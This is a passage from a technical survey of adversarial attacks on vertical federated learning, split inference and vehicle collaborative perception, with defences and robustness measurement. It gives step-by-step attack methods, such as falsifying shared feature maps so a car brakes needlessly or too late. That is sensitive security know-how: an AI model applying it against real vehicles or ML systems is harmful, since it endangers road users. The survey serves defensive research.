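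The Credit result is weaker than it looks because a quarter of unaltered inputs already dominated, as did 52.7% of inputs drawn at random from the attacker's feature range. The limited black-box attack did only slightly better, at 54.1%. On CIFAR-10, no random inputs dominated.

Ordinary adversarial examples were much less effective at controlling the joint prediction, dominating in only 1.78% of cases on CIFAR-10 and 0.20% on MNIST. Pang and colleagues made them with the one-step gradient sign method, so a stronger attack might have done better. But an ordinary attack is designed for one combination of inputs, so there is no reason to expect it to work when the other party's input changes.

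An attacker's influence also depends on how many of the features it holds. When each party held 14 of the 28 columns of an MNIST image, less than 1% of the attacker's unaltered inputs dominated the joint prediction, but 72.4% did when the attacker held 19 columns. Adding parties made attacks less successful, because each party then held fewer features. On MNIST, the limited white-box attack succeeded 34.5% of the time with two parties, 9.4% with three and 3.2% with five. On CIFAR-10, it still succeeded 49.3% of the time with five. Pang and colleagues say that most real systems have two parties and none has more than four.

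The attack could also increase the attacker's share of the payment for a prediction. Pang and colleagues estimated each party's share from how strongly the output responded to that party's input. On the NUS-WIDE dataset, the attack raised the attacker's estimated share from 0.49 to 0.86.

### Defences against dominating inputs

Checking the attacker's raw inputs is a weak defence. A classifier trained to tell limited dominating inputs from normal ones scored 0.54, where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect classifier scores 1. Pang and colleagues tested three other defences.

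| Defence | Effect on the attack | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Grouping similar embeddings to detect an attack | 60% to 85% of embeddings correctly identified at the 95% threshold | Access to the attacker's embeddings, and known examples of both kinds |
| Adversarial training on ordinary adversarial examples | Success changed from 34.5% to 33.4% on MNIST, and from 87.6% to 96.0% on Credit | Clean accuracy fell from 77.35% to 73.13% on NUS-WIDE, with little change on the other datasets |
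| Further training on dominating inputs | Stopped 64.2% of known dominating inputs on MNIST and 94.0% on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy rose by 0.04% on MNIST and fell by 0.62% on CIFAR-10 |

The detector performed modestly, since half the embeddings in the test were normal and guessing would have scored 50%. Further training appears effective and appears to need few resources, but the experiment only retested inputs found before that training. An attacker could compute new inputs against the updated model, and Pang and colleagues doubt that further training can prevent this. Further training works by giving the honest party more influence, which that party could later abuse.

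To find dominating inputs for such training, Pang and colleagues built a testing tool that the parties run together. The tool randomly alters one party's inputs and keeps the changes that reduce the other party's influence. The other party reports this influence as a single number instead of revealing its data. The tool found 2,320 dominating inputs in 92 hours across the six datasets.

### Choosing which parties to corrupt

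*Constructing Adversarial Examples for Vertical Federated Learning* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2024) studies an outsider who can alter the messages between some of the parties and the server. The attacker does not know the models or the other parties' embeddings, but sees the probabilities that the server returns. Because the system allows parties to resend lost messages, the attacker can query the server up to 2,000 times about the same case.

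The attacker first has to choose which parties to corrupt. An attacker able to corrupt two of seven parties has 21 possible pairs to choose from, and one able to corrupt three of 28 has 3,276 possible sets. Yao and colleagues treat this choice as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler facing slot machines with unknown payouts has to divide the plays between trying new machines and using the best one found so far. Here, each set of parties is a machine, and its payout is the attack's success rate on a batch of cases.

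A standard solution, Thompson sampling, records each set's average success and the uncertainty of that average. In every round, it draws a random value around each average, with a wider spread for sets it has tried less often, and attacks the set with the highest draw. Yao and colleagues' version also skips sets that look hopeless. If the leading set succeeds 70% of the time on average, it skips a set that has never done better than 55% but keeps one that averages 50% and regularly reaches 80%. They proved that the expected number of rounds wasted on a hopeless set stays below a constant, whereas with plain Thompson sampling it can grow with the logarithm of the number of rounds.

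For each chosen set of parties, the attacker estimates gradients from random changes to the embeddings and updates the perturbation as PGD does. Across six datasets, this attack succeeded 38% to 99% of the time when aiming for a particular label. The choice of parties made a large difference. In one test, seven parties each held a strip of a clothing image, and the search selected parties 1 and 7. If the strips are numbered in order, these parties held the two edges of the image, a choice an attacker would probably not have guessed.

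In the clothing test, the search tried all the pairs for 80 rounds of 128 images each before narrowing them down. With up to 2,000 queries per image, this stage could take up to about 20 million queries. Attack success generally rose with the query limit, so a server could make the attack harder by allowing fewer repeated queries.

Yao and colleagues tested three defences on the clothing images:

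- **Randomized smoothing** adds random noise to the embeddings and takes a majority vote over 100 runs of the top model. It only slightly reduced the success of untargeted attacks with a small budget, while multiplying the top model's work by 100.
- **Dropout** randomly switches off 30% of the units in parts of the top model. It also had only a slight effect on these attacks.
- **Manifold projection** passes the embeddings through an extra network trained to reproduce clean ones, which tends to remove unusual changes. It cut the success of the same attacks by 35% to 72%, at the cost of training and running that network.

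All three defenses made larger-budget targeted attacks less successful, but none stopped them completely. Yao and colleagues give no figures for the defenses' effect on clean accuracy.

### Newer attacks by a participant

A participant can also alter its own embedding directly instead of its raw data. According to Yao and colleagues, *Hijack Vertical Federated Learning Models As One Party* (2022) did this by using queries to estimate the best change. *HASSLE* (2025) looks for a single embedding that produces the target label whatever the other parties send. The attacker starts with the embedding of a case that has the target label and improves it using the gradients the server returns during training. The attack combines evasion with poisoning, because the embedding keeps appearing in training with that label and the top model learns to associate the two.

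*VTarbel* (2025) studies a participant who tries to make a system with detectors output a specific wrong label. It describes robustness to adversarial perturbations in vertical federated learning as underexplored. In *On the Inference (In-)Security of Vertical Federated Learning* (2025), the attacker adds one small perturbation to its data and another to its bottom model. The attacker computes both in advance and keeps the resulting embedding close to the normal one, which makes detection harder. The paper proposes auditing the joint predictions as a defence.

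### Split inference

In split inference, one party has the whole input but only part of the model. A device such as a camera runs the first layers and sends the resulting features to a server, which runs the remaining layers. The server returns the result or keeps it for further analysis (*How Breakable Is Privacy*, 2025).

An attacker who controls the connection can alter the features on their way to the server. If the server sends the label back to the device, the attacker could replace the label instead. Altering the features is more useful when the server itself acts on the label, for example by unlocking a door. If the server does not check what it receives, the attacker can record the features of an authorized person's face and resend them later, without an adversarial example. A perturbation budget matters only if the server compares the features with what it expects.

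An input budget approximates what a person would notice, but nobody looks at the features, so a feature budget approximates what a detector would flag. Yao and colleagues, whose attack also alters features in transit, set the limit as a fraction of the range of values in the embeddings under attack. If those values run from −2 to 4 and the fraction is 0.3, each number can change by up to 1.8. The common image budget of 8/255 is much smaller, at about 3% of a pixel's range.

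These percentages are not directly comparable, because the effect of a feature change depends on the model. In the linear example with 1,000 inputs and weights of ±0.01, changing every input by 0.03 changed the output by 0.3. If that output were a feature sent to a server, an attacker with an input budget of 0.03 could change it by more than a feature budget of 0.1 allows. The scale of the features is also arbitrary. A designer could multiply them all by ten and divide the next layer's weights by ten without changing any prediction, but a fixed feature budget would then allow only a tenth of the effect. Setting the budget as a fraction of the features' range avoids this scaling problem.

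Unlike someone holding a picture in front of the camera, an attacker who alters features can also create combinations that no real image would produce. Manifold projection targets such combinations, but Yao and colleagues tested it with several parties, not with a single device that supplies every feature.

Much of the research on split inference concerns privacy rather than attacks on predictions. *What Your Features Reveal* (2025) reconstructs input images from the features, using an attack trained on fewer than 4,096 pairs of images and features. *Latency-Optimal Adaptive Split Inference for Privacy-Preserving Cloud-Edge-End Collaboration* (2026) encrypts the features so that the servers cannot read them, but it assumes that every party follows the protocol, so its guarantees do not cover tampering. Adding an authentication code to each message would let the server detect changes made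 in transit, but a dishonest device could still attach a valid code to any features it chose to send.

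## False messages between vehicles that share what they see

In collaborative perception, as in split inference, a message with a valid signature can still contain false data. A car's owner, or anyone who breaks into its software, can alter what the car transmits.

A single vehicle's view has gaps. A parked truck hides whatever is behind it, and lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses, records fewer points from distant objects. *Collaborative Perception for Autonomous Driving* (Ren, Chen and Zhang, 2022) reviews how messages from nearby vehicles and roadside sensors can fill these gaps.

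### From sensor data to the brakes

Most recent systems share feature maps. A feature map divides the surrounding area, seen from above, into a grid and stores a list of numbers for each cell. Hu, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *CP-Guard+*, use maps of 32 by 32 cells with 256 numbers in each. A typical system repeats these steps 10 to 20 times a second:

1. Each vehicle runs its lidar data through a neural network, the encoder, which outputs a feature map.
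2. Each vehicle sends its map to the others, along with its own position and heading.
3. The receiver aligns every map with its own position. If the sender is 30 m ahead and there is a car 10 m in front of it, the features of that car belong 40 m ahead of the receiver.
4. The receiver fuses the maps cell by cell, for example by averaging them.
5. A detector turns the fused map into boxes around objects, each with a label and a confidence score.
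6. A tracker links the boxes from successive frames into paths, and a predictor extends each path a few seconds into the future.
7. A planner compares the predicted paths with the receiver's own route and decides whether to brake or steer.

An adversarial feature map targets the detector's classifier, which decides whether each candidate box contains a vehicle or only background. A misclassification is dangerous only if it changes the planner's decision.

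A sender can also disrupt the alignment step by giving a false position, as the attack *AdvGPS* (2024) does. Accidental errors can do similar damage. Ren and colleagues cite evidence that, with realistic positioning errors, some systems detect objects less well than a single vehicle alone.

### What a dishonest vehicle can falsify

| What vehicles share | Main advantage | Main drawback | What a dishonest sender can do |
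|---|---|---|---|
| Raw sensor data | Keeps all the information | Needs a lot of bandwidth | Add or delete lidar points to imitate a car or an empty road |
| Feature maps | Smaller messages that keep much of the detail | Vehicles need compatible models | Change the numbers in any cell |
| Finished detections | Very small messages | Loses detail and is sensitive to positioning errors | Add, move or leave out a box |

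Finished detections are the easiest messages to falsify. When boxes overlap, the receiver usually keeps the one with the highest confidence, so a misplaced box with a confidence of 0.99 replaces a correct box with 0.90. The sender doesn't have to fool a classifier, so the false box is not an adversarial example. False raw data has to look like something a lidar could record, with points on the visible side of a car and none behind it.

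*From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (Zhang, Zhang and Mao, 2026) describes feature maps as the hardest to attack. The attacker has to send a false map before seeing the other vehicles' maps for the same moment, and the receiver then combines it with theirs. But vehicles that share features usually run the same model, so the attacker can study its own copy of the model.

Giving vehicles different models may not protect them. Zhang and colleagues tested a system that translates features between different encoders. An attack prepared on one encoder moved the detected car to roughly the intended place in 87.5% of cases when the victim used a different encoder, and in 73.3% when the victim used the same one.

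### How a car appears or vanishes

Suppose each vehicle sends a single number per cell, and the receiver reports a car where the average is above 0.5. Two honest vehicles see empty road and send 0.1 each. If the attacker sends 1.5, the average is 0.57, and the receiver reports a car that isn't there. If the honest vehicles see a real car and send 0.9 each, the attacker can hide it by sending −0.6, which lowers the average to 0.4.

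The attack is harder when there are more honest vehicles. If nine honest vehicles each send 0.1, the attacker has to send more than 4.1 to create a false car. In this simple model, taking the largest number instead of the average would stop the attacker from hiding a real car, but would make it easier to create a false one.

Many systems use attention, which computes a separate weight for each sender in each cell. The weight depends partly on the message, so a false message can increase its own influence. In Where2comm, which saves bandwidth by sending only the most informative cells, part of the weight comes from the sender's confidence map.

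Real feature maps have many numbers per cell, and small changes to them add up just as changes to pixels do. The attacker typically runs PGD on the feature map, raising the confidence of boxes that overlap the chosen place to create a fake car, or lowering it to hide a real one.

### From widespread errors to persistent false cars

Tu and colleagues introduced attacks on shared feature maps in *Adversarial Attacks On Multi-Agent Communication* (2021). Their attack caused as many detection errors as possible without targeting a particular object. *On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception* (USENIX Security, 2024) made the attack more precise. The attacker simulates the laser reflections from a car at a chosen place, encodes them, and uses the result as the starting point for the false features. The same method can make a chosen car disappear.

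Tao, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared these attacks with their own, MVIG, in *Learning Mutual View Information Graph for Adaptive Adversarial Collaborative Perception*. They used scenes from the driving simulator CARLA, with three to five connected vehicles and one attacker. The last column gives the change in average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that combines how many real objects the detector finds with how many of its boxes are correct.

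| Attack | Aim | Success without a defence | Change in average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tu and colleagues (2021) | Errors anywhere | 100% | −62.7 |
| Data fabrication (2024) | Add a car | 92.4% | −1.9 |
| Data fabrication (2024) | Remove a car | 98.0% | −3.6 |
| Blind area confusion (2025) | Errors where the victim cannot see | 99.2% | −16.7 |
| MVIG (2026) | Add a car | 94.3% | −1.8 |
| MVIG (2026) | Remove a car | 96.8% | −4.2 |

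The targeted attacks hardly change average precision because they affect one object among many, but that object could be directly in front of the victim. The 2021 attack does much more damage but is much easier to notice, and three of the four defences in the comparison detected it every time. These tests measured detection errors and did not simulate whether a car would brake or crash.

MVIG looks for places that no honest vehicle can see, because nobody can contradict a false car there. The attack has four steps:

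1. From earlier messages, the attacker works out which areas each vehicle sees as free, occupied or unknown.
2. A neural network predicts where a false car would be least likely to raise suspicion two frames later.
3. PGD computes the features of a false car at that place.
4. The attacker moves the false car smoothly through the next few frames and stops when the risk of discovery becomes too high.

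MVIG improved on the 2024 attack mainly against CAD, the 2024 study's defence, in which vehicles exchange maps of free and occupied space. CAD stopped 83.5% of the false cars from the 2024 attack but only 32.0% of MVIG's, because the exchanged maps also show the attacker where the blind spots are. Defences that exchange no such maps stopped only 12% to 18% of false cars from either attack, and MVIG had little or no advantage against them.

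The longer a false car lasts, the easier it is to detect. When MVIG kept the car in place for three additional frames, CAD's success rate at detecting it rose from 32.0% to 63.2%. An attacker may still need the car to last, because a tracker may treat an object that appears in only one frame as noise.

Distance also limits the danger. CAD's success rate fell from 40.2% to 14.8% when MVIG could choose places from a 50 m zone instead of a 15 m one, but the victim has less reason to brake for a false car that is farther away. Zhang and colleagues raise this objection to an earlier blind-spot attack, *Pretend Benign* (2025), whose nearest false detection in one representative scene was more than 20 m from the victim.

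### When a detection error changes the driving

Zhang and Mao had also worked on the 2024 study. Their new attack, PosePert, falsifies the position of a real car that is close to the victim and in plain view. In each frame, the false position is within 0.5 m of the true one, and the errors build up over several frames.

Suppose a car is driving straight in the next lane. In three frames, 0.1 seconds apart, the attacker places it 0, 0.25 and 0.5 m closer to the victim's lane. The car now appears to be moving sideways at 2.5 m/s. A predictor that extends this motion for two seconds puts the car another 5 m sideways, more than the width of a typical lane.

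Real trackers smooth out some of this movement. In the experiments, the shifts caused a tracking error of about 1.4 m, which led to an average prediction error of roughly 3 to 5 m.

In each frame, the attack works as follows:

1. The attacker tracks the surrounding traffic with its own sensors and picks a car near the victim, usually in an adjacent lane.
2. PGD finds the series of small shifts that brings the car's predicted path closest to the victim's.
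3. The attacker simulates what four lidars would record if the car were in the shifted position, then encodes the result.
4. The attacker multiplies these features by a factor of 1.2 to 3, depending on the model, so that they outweigh the honest vehicles' features.
5. A small neural network makes final corrections, and the attacker sends the map.

The attacker doesn't know the victim's tracker, predictor or planner, so it uses a surrogate predictor to plan the shifts. The attack also works in reverse, moving an obstacle out of the victim's lane so that the victim brakes too late.

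| Test | Number of cases | Result | Effect on driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single frames, simulated | 300 | Car moved to roughly the intended place in 75–94% | Not measured |
| Single frames, recorded by real vehicles | 200 | Same result in 76% | Not measured |
| Several frames, simulated recordings | 102 | Dangerous prediction in 19–50% | None, because recorded traffic cannot react |
| Several frames, real recordings | 45 | Dangerous prediction in 7–11% | None, because recorded traffic cannot react |
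| Live simulation, car moved into the lane | 12 | 9 successes | Braking on a clear road |
| Live simulation, obstacle moved out of the lane | 10 | 4 successes | Late braking, with at least one collision |

In the recordings, a prediction counted as dangerous if it put the other car within 3 m of the victim, close enough to trigger emergency braking in common driving software. Only three to five of the real recordings produced such a prediction, depending on how much the attacker knew about the victim's predictor.

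The live simulations provide the most direct evidence, because the victim could respond to the false messages. Zhang and colleagues ran them in CARLA with two connected vehicles, the victim and the attacker. When the attacker made a car appear to enter the lane, the victim slowed by an average of 11.7 km/h, about half its speed, within a second. This deceleration, about 3.3 m/s², is less than half that of full emergency braking on a dry road, but it could still surprise a driver following closely.

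The victim normally began braking 2.6 seconds before a possible collision. In the four successful attacks that made a stopped vehicle appear to be out of the lane, it began braking with less than 1.5 seconds left. In the worst case, it was still travelling at 22 km/h 0.1 seconds before impact.

With so few runs, the true success rates could be very different from those measured. The 95% confidence interval is about 43% to 95% for the false braking and 12% to 74% for the late braking. The victim also had no honest partner whose messages could have outweighed the attacker's.

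### Checking whether vehicles agree

Many defences look for disagreement between vehicles. ROBOSAC, introduced in *Among Us* (2023), picks a random subset of the other vehicles, fuses their maps with the receiver's own and compares the resulting boxes with those the receiver detects alone. If the boxes agree well enough, the receiver uses that subset. Otherwise, it tries another.

The receiver may need many attempts to find a pair of honest partners. If two of its four partners are dishonest, both vehicles in a random pair are honest only one time in six, so the receiver needs six attempts on average. In *All Vehicles Can Lie*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured an average of 4.7 to 10.4 checks per frame with five vehicles, depending on the number of attackers, and up to 46 in a single frame.

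ROBOSAC also compares whole scenes, so a false car has little effect on the overall agreement. In Tao and colleagues' tests, ROBOSAC stopped the 2021 attack every time but only 12% to 15% of the targeted attacks.

CAD instead checks individual areas and flags any where the fused detections conflict with a vehicle's own map of free space over more than about 2.7 m². A false car 4 m long and 2 m wide on an empty road covers 8 m², well above the threshold. But shifting the reported position of a real car of that size 0.5 m sideways makes it cover only 2 m² of empty road, so CAD does not flag it.

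The table shows the percentage of PosePert attacks that each defence detected when tuned to raise false alarms on 5% of clean cases. LUCIA and MADE look mainly for unusual features. Zhang and colleagues designed PoseGuard to defend against their own attack.

| Defence | Single frames, simulated | Single frames, real | Several frames, simulated | Several frames, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAD | 47–73 | 21.5 | 5–13 | 5.5–6.5 |
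| LUCIA | 7–10 | 6.5 | 5–8.5 | 4.4 |
| MADE | 8–9 | 7.0 | 7–7.5 | 5.5 |
| PoseGuard | 96–99 | 80.5 | 58–84 | 49–53 |

Random guessing would catch 5% of attacks at this false-alarm rate, so LUCIA and MADE were almost useless here. CAD did better on single frames because many of those shifts were larger, up to 2 m.

### Looking for unusual features

LUCIA compares entire feature maps and gives less weight to vehicles whose maps differ most from the others. A map in Zhang and colleagues' experiments has about 140,000 cells, and PosePert changes so few of them that the average trust value LUCIA assigned to the attacker fell only from 0.509 to 0.494.

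PoseGuard compares features only around objects that could affect the receiver's driving, and only if the fused detection differs from what the receiver detects alone. This adds less than 5 milliseconds per frame. In the live simulations, PoseGuard detected the attack in all 22 runs.

PoseGuard's 5% false-alarm rate could be a problem in practice. If it checked one object ten times a second and the errors were independent, it would raise a false alarm about every two seconds. The preliminary checks should make false alarms less frequent, but the single-frame tests did not include them. PoseGuard also detects a problem without correcting it, and how to respond remains future work.

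CP-Guard+ subtracts each sender's feature map from the receiver's. When two honest vehicles see the same scene, much of the shared background cancels out. A neural network then checks whether the remaining differences look malicious. Hu and colleagues trained and tested it on 42,200 labelled examples from a simulated dataset, V2X-Sim, using five kinds of attack that mostly disturb the whole feature map.

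At a perturbation budget of 0.25, CP-Guard+ detected 97.4% of malicious maps and wrongly flagged 0.09% of honest ones. At that rate, a vehicle receiving maps from four partners at ten frames a second would get about one false alarm every 28 seconds. At a budget of 0.10, detection fell to 82.1%, largely because CP-Guard+ missed over 40% of maps altered by the gradient sign method or random noise. Both are weak attacks, so some of the missed maps may have done little harm.

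Attacks that the detector had not seen in training were harder to catch. At a budget of 0.10, average detection fell to 73.6%, and detection of the gradient sign method fell to 28.6%. The paper reports only a small drop at 0.25, but its results for each unseen attack are identical to those when the same attack was included in training, and they do not match the printed average. The 0.25 results are therefore not reliable evidence that CP-Guard+ recognizes new attacks.

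The table shows how well each defence restored detection on V2X-Sim with one attacker and a budget of 0.25, averaged over three strong attacks. The time per frame comes from the median speeds Hu and colleagues report for a server with four graphics processors.

| Defence | Average precision | Time per frame |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.2 | Not given |
| ROBOSAC | 62.2 | 48 ms |
| MADE | 65.3 | 18 ms |
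| CP-Guard+ | 71.9 | 14 ms |
| No attack | 79.9 | Not given |

All three defences would fit within the 100 milliseconds available at ten frames a second, but ROBOSAC would use almost all of the 50 milliseconds available at twenty. CP-Guard+ was not always the most accurate. Against the Carlini-Wagner attack with a budget of 0.5, MADE restored precision to 64.7 and CP-Guard+ restored it to 60.6.

### When several vehicles lie

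A defence that trusts vehicles whose features are similar to the others' can fail when there are several attackers. Suppose the receiver has one honest partner and three attackers as partners. Features differ by 1 between the two honest vehicles and between any two attackers, but by 3 between an honest vehicle and an attacker. An honest vehicle's average distance from the other four is then (1 + 3 + 3 + 3)/4 = 2.5, and an attacker's is (1 + 1 + 3 + 3)/4 = 2.0, so the defence trusts the attackers more.

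He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GLST*, tested this with the Pretend Benign attack on a simulated Where2comm system. The attack alters features mainly where the victim is uncertain and largely preserves confident detections. With one attacker, it added fewer than two false boxes per frame, compared with about 29 for PGD. The table gives average precision on a scale from 0 to 1, which was 0.91 without an attack.

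| Attackers | No defence | ROBOSAC | LUCIA | GLST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.22 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.79 |
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.66 | 0.13 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.11 | 0.67 |

LUCIA was the best defence against one attacker but almost useless against two. The two attackers computed their perturbations without coordinating, but they had the same objective, which may have been enough to make their features similar.

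GLST, the defence by He and colleagues, combines three trust scores. The first compares whole maps, much as LUCIA does. The second measures differences in cells where the receiver detects something but is unsure what it is. The third compares the pattern of features in those cells with the receiver's own. GLST weights the scores by 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2 respectively, adds them, and reduces the influence of vehicles with low totals.

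GLST's advantage over ROBOSAC depends on the attack. It was only 0.01 with three Pretend Benign attackers, and with four PGD attackers both defences reached 0.68. He and colleagues call GLST lightweight but give no timings. They also do not report how well the receiver would detect objects alone, so it is unclear how much sharing still helps when four partners send false messages.

### Trusting no vehicle

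GLST, ROBOSAC and CP-Guard+ assume that the receiver's own data are sound. Yu and colleagues drop this assumption because an attacker could use a laser to interfere with the receiver's lidar. Their method, PRBI, relies on traffic changing little from one frame to the next. It compares the current boxes with those from the last trusted frame, dividing the number of matching boxes by the number of distinct boxes in the two frames. This similarity averaged about 0.8 in normal traffic and rarely exceeded 0.3 under attack.

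When the similarity falls below a threshold, PRBI does the following:

1. It splits the vehicles, including the receiver, into two groups.
2. It fuses each group's maps separately and compares the boxes with those from the last trusted frame.
3. If a group passes, every vehicle in it gets a point.
4. From the share of passes, PRBI estimates the number of attackers.
5. It estimates how likely each vehicle is to be honest, puts the most suspicious ones together in the next frame and repeats the process until the estimates settle.

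Each attacker has about a one-in-two chance of being outside a given random group, so a group contains none of the k attackers with probability about 1/2ᵏ. If a quarter of the checks pass, PRBI estimates that there are log₂ 4 = 2 attackers.

In simulated tests with five vehicles, PRBI identified every attacker, even when four of the vehicles were malicious, so unlike majority voting, it doesn't need an honest majority. It needed 2.5 checks per frame on average and usually took two to four frames to reach a decision. It wrongly labelled honest vehicles as malicious 6% of the time with two attackers, but never with one, three or four.

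PRBI took much longer to reach a final decision in larger groups. It needed about 100 frames with 15 vehicles and up to 500 with 20. At ten frames a second, that is about 10 seconds and up to 50 seconds, although PRBI can exclude suspicious vehicles before then.

PRBI's benefit looks smaller when compared with a vehicle that receives no messages. With two attackers and V2VNet, a common fusion method, PRBI restored average precision to 69.9. A vehicle on its own reached 56.4, and sharing without an attack reached 80.7, so PRBI kept about 55% of the benefit of sharing.

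PRBI also assumes that the first frame is correct, so an attacker who sends false data from the start could corrupt the reference for later frames.

### Attackers who know the defence

PoseGuard mainly detects the enlarged features that PosePert uses to outweigh honest vehicles. An attacker who knows this can leave the features at their normal size and skip the final corrections. On the real recordings, this lowered the attack's success rate on single frames from 76% to 58%, but it also lowered PoseGuard's detection rate from 80.5% to 9%. The attacker loses much less than the defender here, though Zhang and colleagues describe the change as a trade-off for the attacker. They did not report driving tests of this version, so it may be less effective at causing false braking.

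Hu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test CP-Guard+ against attackers who adapt to it. Since the detector is a neural network, an attacker with a copy of it could add its output to the PGD objective and look for features that fool both the detector and the perception model. He and colleagues also did not test an attack designed to evade GLST's three scores.

PRBI's similarity measure makes it weak against attacks that add or remove a single car. If a scene contains 20 cars and an attacker adds one, 20 of the 21 distinct boxes still match, which gives a similarity of 0.95. Removing one of the 20 cars also gives 0.95. Both scores are above the roughly 0.8 that PRBI treats as normal for traffic, so neither change looks suspicious. Yu and colleagues tested PRBI against PGD and similar attacks that disrupt the whole scene, so its 100% identification rate is little evidence of how well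 it detects targeted attacks.

An attacker could also alternate between false and honest maps. PRBI relies on the assumption that a malicious vehicle never passes a check, so a vehicle that sent honest maps in some of the checked frames would collect points and look less suspicious.

### How far simulated results carry over

The 2026 experiments used simulations and recordings, and none attacked a vehicle on the road. The tests of MVIG, GLST and PRBI used only simulated data. Zhang and colleagues tested PosePert on both simulated data and V2X-Real, a set of recordings from real vehicles and roadside sensors, which allows a partial comparison between simulated and real data.

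With the same fusion method, PosePert moved a car to roughly the intended place about as often in real data (76%) as in simulated data (75%). Dangerous predictions occurred in 19–50% of simulated scenarios but only 7–11% of real ones. Success at fooling the detector is therefore a poor guide to how often an attack would affect driving. The real recordings also contain different traffic situations from the simulations, so sensor noise may explain only part of the difference.

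Defences also did worse on real data. CAD builds its maps of free space from lidar points, and on the real recordings these maps often conflicted even without an attack, which caused false alarms. Raising the alarm threshold avoids most of these, but CAD then misses more attacks.

PosePert took 36 milliseconds per frame on a server with a powerful graphics processor, and a car's computer might be slower. The live simulations used low speeds and open-source driving software, and commercial systems may have unpublished defences. Zhang and colleagues assumed separate modules for detection, tracking and planning, and did not test systems in which a single neural network handles all three.

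A vehicle could also ignore messages about anything its own sensors can see clearly. PosePert would then lose its best targets, which are nearby cars in plain view. But the vehicle would still need messages about hidden objects, which it cannot check for itself. Zhang and colleagues regard deciding when to rely on local sensors as an open problem.

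## How robustness is measured and certified

The attack results described so far are hard to compare because researchers calculate success rates over different sets of inputs, use attacks of different strengths and allow different budgets. Even a careful test can't rule out that a stronger attack would do more damage. A certificate rules this out with a proof, but usually only for small changes.

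### Four measures

Suppose an attacker alters ten images to fool a surrogate model, then sends them to the victim. The table shows whether each model labels each image correctly before and after the change.

| Image | Surrogate, before | Surrogate, after | Victim, before | Victim, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| 2 | Right | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| 3 | Right | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
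| 4 | Right | Wrong | Right | Right |
| 5 | Right | Wrong | Right | Right |
| 6 | Right | Right | Right | Right |
| 7 | Right | Right | Right | Right |
| 8 | Wrong | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| 9 | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| 10 | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |

The victim labels eight of the ten unaltered images correctly, so its clean accuracy is 80%. Its robust accuracy is the share of all images that it still labels correctly under attack. Only images 4 to 7 qualify, so its robust accuracy is 40%.

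The attack success rate usually covers only the images that the victim labelled correctly before the attack. If the victim labelled eight of ten images correctly and the attack changed the label of four of those eight, the rate is 50%. Some papers divide by all ten images and count every wrong label, including the two that were wrong before the attack, which would give 60%.

The transfer rate used by Li and colleagues counts only images 1 to 5, which both models label correctly before the attack and the surrogate mislabels after it. The victim also mislabels three of these five, so the rate is 60%.

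With the first definition of success, robust accuracy equals clean accuracy multiplied by one minus the success rate, or 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. A model can therefore have low robust accuracy even if attacks rarely succeed. For example, internal attack lowered the accuracy of the locally trained CIFAR-10 models described earlier only from 0.38 on clean images to 0.33.

Certified accuracy is the share of images that a model labels correctly and for which a proof rules out any change of label within a stated radius. Suppose a proof covers the attacker's whole budget but works only for images 6 and 7. The certified accuracy is then 20%, and the share of images that would withstand every permitted attack is between 20% and 40%.

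### Why a weak attack flatters a model

An attack can prove that an adversarial example exists by finding one, but it can also miss examples that exist. Robust accuracy measured with attacks is therefore an upper bound on the true value, and a weak attack makes that bound too high.

In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), models trained with one method had a robust accuracy of 51.31% under 50 steps of PGD at an l∞ budget of 8/255, but only 42.43% under AutoAttack, a stronger set of attacks. Models trained on examples from the gradient sign method had the highest clean accuracy of the four methods compared, 84.89%, but a robust accuracy of 0.00% under AutoAttack. At a budget of 4/255, the same method reached 61.58%, within one percentage point of the best result. This sudden failure is called catastrophic overfitting. The model learns to resist the single-step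 attack used in its training but remains defenceless against stronger ones.

Two strong attacks can each miss adversarial examples that the other finds. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) compared GRS and sAA, two attacks that may change only a few pixels. Across 13 CIFAR-10 tests, GRS fooled models on 455 images where sAA failed, and sAA fooled them on 263 where GRS failed. With a limit of 20 pixels, one adversarially trained network had a robust accuracy of 34.8% under GRS and 35.2% under sAA, but it classified only 31.9% of images correctly under both attacks.

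The same problem affects federated results. In *Characterizing Internal Evasion Attacks in Federated Learning*, attacks on undefended FedAvg and FedEM clients did more damage as the number of PGD steps rose. The main results use only ten steps, so they may overstate FedEM's robustness.

### Gradient masking and adaptive attacks

Gradient masking makes a model look robust by depriving the attacker of a useful gradient. For example, a defence might round every pixel to the nearest 0.1 before classification. Moving a pixel from 0.52 to 0.53 then has no effect, because both values round to 0.5. The gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere, so PGD cannot use it to choose a direction. But moving the pixel from 0.54 to 0.56 changes the rounded value from 0.5 to 0.6, so small changes can still alter the label.

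An attacker who knows about the rounding can ignore it when computing the gradient and include it when checking the result. This is an adaptive attack, an attack designed for a particular defence. If the defence adds random noise, the attacker can average the gradient over many runs. If the defence includes a detector, the attacker can look for inputs that fool both the classifier and the detector.

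Some results suggest that a defence is masking gradients:

- **A transferred attack beats a white-box attack.** A white-box attacker could use the transferred inputs too, so the white-box test must have been too weak.
- **Accuracy stays high at a huge budget.** With pixel values from 0 to 1, an l∞ budget of 0.5 lets an attacker turn every image the same grey, so no classifier should do better than guessing.

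*Auto-ART* (2026) used an automatic check for masking, which detected 11 of 12 known cases. The sample is small, and the paper's 95% confidence interval for the detection rate runs from 64% to 100%.

PELTA deliberately masks the gradient by hiding a model's first layers in protected hardware. It does not change the model itself, so the high robust accuracy that Queyrut and colleagues reported under PGD measures only how well the hardware obstructs that attack.

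Adaptive attacks can completely change the assessment of a defence, as the tests of PoseGuard showed. But they are slow to design and depend on the tester's skill. According to RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers, they "cannot be standardized".

### AutoAttack and the RobustBench leaders

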